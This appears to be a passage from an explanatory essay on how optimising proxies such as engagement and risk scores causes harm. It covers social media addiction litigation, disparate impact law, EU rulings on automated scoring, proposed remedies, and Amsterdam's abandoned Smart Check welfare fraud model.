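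Tennessee had been trying its own case in state court that summer, and the jury heard Meta's side. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. If that were always true, even a company with λ = 0 would keep children safe, and Béjar's account would be wrong. A data scientist said that Instagram aimed to increase teenagers' number of "sessions", not their total time in the app, though he admitted that the time had risen too (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Sessions are still a proxy, and a teenager who can't stop checking the app would increase them. Tennessee's suit also ended in a settlement in August (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*).

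The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta filed its appeal in July. YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico too. A second Los Angeles trial, brought by two teenagers, ended at the start of November when Snap, the last of four defendants, settled on confidential terms.

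More than 6,000 other cases are waiting in two large groups, one in California's courts and one in the federal courts. Judges picked test cases to show what juries would do with the rest. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes several law professors who point out that settlements defeat this purpose. Settlements involve no admission of liability and set no precedent, and they leave a single jury's award to one woman as the main guide to what thousands of claims are worth.

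### The defence and free speech

Meta mainly argues that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a serious argument in any one person's case, because the average effects in experiments have been small. Gregory Dickinson, one of the professors Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defences, particularly on causation, and are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict.

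The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Lawyers for the plaintiffs therefore attacked design features such as infinite scroll. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers the ranking itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's recommendations are its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from a claim about them. But if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect them.

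The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because of both laws, according to *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), an article on the local news site The Piñon Post. Meta can still agree to changes that a court might not be able to impose. Its settlement with the states includes a two-hour default daily limit for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and the option of a feed that isn't personalised (Shahid, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, 2026).

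Critics see the Meta settlement as a way round the Constitution. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports the concern that some of the terms would not have survived if a law or a court had required them. He also quotes a lawyer at the campaign group Common Sense Media, who called the deal imperfect but said it contained many of the protections her group had fought for. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects that the deal harms all users by building age checks into the platforms.

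Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, is troubled by the payment terms of Meta's settlement. Meta will pay the states at least $12 billion, and $5 billion more if they persuade its competitors to accept similar commitments. Keller has found no precedent for a company paying officials to impose rules on its rivals. The arrangement also gives the states a number to maximise, which rises with each competitor that signs, whether or not the terms help teenagers.

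### Unequal effects without intent

American discrimination law can impose liability for harm that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate. This kind of liability, called *disparate impact*, applies to practices that disadvantage a protected group and lack a good enough justification.

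In employment cases about race or sex, the argument has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has a markedly unequal effect. Under a rule of thumb from 1978, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If software recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 70%.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
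3. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the employer as well with a less unequal effect, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

The third step works well for faulty proxies. The new label for the medical cost score shows that such an alternative can exist even for a tool nobody designed to discriminate.

The leading test case for applying the doctrine to hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated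 the screening of applicants to it. Like Ayres and Balkin, she saw a danger in letting employers escape their duties by giving a human task to software.

In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim, and in July 2025 she extended this to people screened by HiredScore, a tool Workday had bought. She did not decide in either order whether the software puts older people at a disadvantage. Workday denies that it does and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Age claims are harder to win because an employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age to justify the practice.

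The federal government has meanwhile pulled back from enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows, arguing that it pushes employers to balance their workforce by race. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law closed its pending disparate impact cases that autumn, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people like Mobley can still sue. But they have to find the pattern themselves, which is hard because a rejected applicant doesn't see the selection rates.

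### Scores and feeds in European law

European law gives people rights over the score itself. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. UnitedHealth and Workday have also argued that someone else decides, but under the European test, the answer would depend on how much the person deciding relies on the number.

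A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), arose after a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the score. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result, much like the sensitivity explanations that did comparatively well in the study by Binns and colleagues. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

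The main law for feeds is the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design poses, including risks to mental well-being, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone intended harm, or that a particular feature injured a particular teenager, which was the hard part of the American cases.

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. In its view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding and could respond to it before any final decision.

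## Ways to reduce the harm

Lawsuits and fines mostly come after the harm. An institution can act earlier by choosing a better measure, limiting how strongly a system optimises for it, giving people a way to challenge decisions, or deciding not to automate them.

### Choosing a better measure

A better label can help a great deal when the records contain some trace of the goal, as it did with the medical cost score. Where they contain none, someone has to measure the goal itself, and Neth suggests a way to decide whether that is worthwhile. Measuring the goal is worth at most the difference between the best result that pursuing it could achieve and the result of maximising the proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, these are 6.64 and 4.25, so measuring beauty would be worth up to about 2.4 units, even in the world that started at 4, where the proxy brought a small gain. In practice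 nobody knows the first figure exactly, but measuring the goal for a small sample of people can give a rough estimate.

An institution can also combine several measures. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a feed that maximised only revenue and engagement quality ended with a total of 14.1, down from 16. If its designers learned to measure content diversity and added it to the proxy, the system would raise all three measured features to about 5.77, for a total of 17.3. That total is higher than the original 16, but community well-being would still fall to zero. Neth points out that a set of proxies can miss whatever nobody can measure.

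An early attempt to combine signals more systematically came from three researchers working at or for Twitter. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated a notification's value to a user as something nobody can observe directly, and estimated it from what the user did:

1. They chose an *anchor*, an action whose meaning they were confident about. They assumed that anyone who pressed "See less often" did not value the notification.
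2. They mapped which actions depend on which. For example, a user has to open a post before replying to it.
3. They used three days of data to calculate the probability that a user valued a notification, given each action.

The probability started at 50%. A click raised it to 65%, following a link raised it to 84%, and a reply raised it to 93%. In an earlier version, a click lowered it to 32%. People tend to look at a post before they press "See less often", so clicks and dislike went together in the data, and the earlier map did not include that connection.

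The method replaces a long list of hand-picked weights, but the results depend heavily on the anchor. If furious users reply without pressing the button, the method counts their replies as evidence of value. The 93% figure looks doubtful now that Epstein and colleagues have found that replies on X barely reflect users' values, although they studied the feed, not notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether their estimates made sense together. They recommended further tests, such as whether the estimates predict survey answers and whether more users complain or leave.

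Some improvements may not require measuring value. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a platform that shows two items at a time. Users generally like popular items, while niche items delight a few people and put off the rest. If those who like a niche item are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never learns who likes the niche item. It could instead show one of each, and drop the niche item for users whose choices suggest they don't want it.

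For a platform that considers only the present visit, this remedy reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises users' utility by 29%. For one that gives each visit 99% of the weight of the visit before, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53%. But users in the model always choose what is best for them, so the remedy could help with a bland feed but does not address posts that exploit anger or weak self-control.

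### Ranking by declared values

Platforms can also ask users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues simulated a feed based on users' ratings of single posts. The feed contained less anger, but it removed many posts by political opponents. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked users about their values instead. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and users give each value a weight between −1 and 1. If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

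In the first experiment, 141 American users compared two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights on values themselves. Those who changed one weight recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 62% of the time. For people who could adjust all 19 values, the new order was almost uncorrelated with X's (average rank correlation of 0.06).

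The method therefore gives users something they can recognise as what they asked for. It is still unknown whether the method benefits them, because each person used it in a single session and the researchers did not measure its effects on mood or attitudes.

Letting users adjust the values in their feeds could also create echo chambers, since they can turn down every value they disagree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users change how common a value is only within a range based on the whole population's feeds. Another option is to mix in posts that express opposing values but that many people appreciate. Either way, someone has to decide how far to override users' wishes. The Northwestern team didn't face such questions about values, because its Bluesky feed reduced the influence of extreme accounts.

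### Stopping, changing the proxy and setting limits

If an institution can't improve the measure enough, it can limit the optimisation, for example by stopping when outcomes start to get worse. This requires knowing only whether outcomes are getting better or worse, not by how much, and Neth finds it plausible for public policy. But the damage may appear late, or outcomes may worsen for an unrelated reason while the proxy is still helping. With AI, people also have to be able to switch the system off. And institutions may have reasons to continue even when the signs are clear, as when Robodebt's savings target gave officials a reason to keep going after tribunals had rejected its income averaging.

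Another approach is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that one version of this reaches the best possible state. At each stage, the designers find which feature would add most to the goal if it got slightly more of the budget, and which would add least. They optimise those two and hold the others fixed. Suppose their feed has reached 7 for revenue, 5 for engagement quality, 5 for diversity and 1 for well-being, which uses the whole budget of 100 and gives a total of 18. Slightly more budget would add most to the total if spent on well-being, and least if spent on revenue. Optimising just those two brings both to 5 and raises the total to 20, the highest possible.

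Neth objects that the designers can't choose the right pair without measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Most remedies of this kind share the problem to some degree, because they also depend on measurements that designers lack. In practice, companies use cruder methods. Facebook, for example, rewarded angry reactions for about three years before it reduced the emoji's weight to zero.

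A hard limit may need less information. In the example with happiness and beauty, if both start at 3 and a rule forbids beauty from falling below 3, the system raises their total from 6 to 6.58. Someone still has to check beauty, but a rough check that it has not fallen is easier than a full measurement.

Limiting the consequences of a decision can reduce harm even if nobody measures the goal. A cap on what the Dutch tax authority could reclaim would have protected honest parents without anyone having to identify them first, although it would not have prevented them from being selected by mistake.

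### Notice, reasons and appeal

People affected by a decision often have information that the proxy lacks. A Robodebt claimant, for example, knew which fortnights they had worked. People can use this information only if they learn of the decision, get reasons specific enough to dispute, and reach someone who can change it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) attributes more of the harm in many welfare fraud cases, including the Dutch scandal, to the lack of such protections than to statistical differences between groups.

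A right of appeal achieves little if people don't use it. Few patients in Medicare Advantage appeal, although most appeals there succeed. An agency can reduce the harm from missed appeals by having staff confirm a debt before collecting it.

Agencies and companies resist these protections partly because the protections require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. According to Narayanan, vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

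### Do reviewers correct the scores?

Caveats about a score do little good if the person using it simply follows the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. According to the paper, the score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity because people anchored on the number.

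Anchoring can undo much of the benefit of a review. In the earlier fraud example, the tool wrongly flagged 49,500 honest claimants, and an independent check left 2,475 of them under suspicion. If the reviewer accepted the score in half of the cases without looking at them, and checked the other half independently, about 26,000 would remain under suspicion.

Experienced staff can catch some scoring errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions by child-welfare call workers who were shown risk scores, some of them wrong because of a calculation error. The workers avoided many of the mistakes that a low score could have caused, and chose to follow up around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. They were less consistent when the score was too high, and clearly corrected such errors only in the highest risk band. That inconsistency is worrying for fraud detection,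 where a score that is too high puts an innocent person under suspicion.

Reviewers can also ignore a useful score. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk tool, then gradually returned towards their old habits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling reviewers that they may overrule the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and showing them how certain its output is and why. Where employers measure how many cases reviewers process, overruling the system should also not harm a reviewer's career.

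### Outside audits and what they miss

In *Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky recommend combining several metrics with qualitative accounts, bringing in outside auditors and involving the people most affected. Outsiders can find faults that a company's own tests miss, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the medical cost score.

But auditors can check the wrong thing, because a tool can treat every group equally and still be useless. Narayanan writes that companies selling hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background greatly raised the score.

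He argues more broadly that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. In Kentucky, the risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more racially biased than judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities, a difference that an audit of the scores alone would not have found.

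Such tests are still useful, because a statistical comparison exposed the fault in the medical cost score. Narayanan accepts them as warning signs but objects to treating a satisfactory result as proof that the whole system is fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of these remedies together in Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. More than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

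The designers chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and postcodes. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision, and staff were trained not to trust the model too much. The city also carried out data protection and human rights assessments, and its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

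In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other inputs in response but continued the project.

Its first test, on applications from the previous year, showed how much the answer depends on the definition of fairness. These are the figures from Lighthouse Reports:

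| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

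To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite for the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the fourth measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

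In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, with real consequences for the people it flagged. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The threshold was probably too low, but that does not explain the reversal. Chance may have played a part, because there were so few applications.

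Accounts of the pilot's results differ. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, which had found almost no improvement, notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

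In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council later agreed. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city could stop the project because it had measured wrongful flags during the pilot and was prepared to act on the result, much as Neth recommends.

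The Pulitzer Center reports that the people involved drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought it had used every tool for responsible AI on "fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people. Research cited by Narayanan suggests that, under some conditions, an agency can do more good by helping more people than by improving the model that selects them.

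Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.
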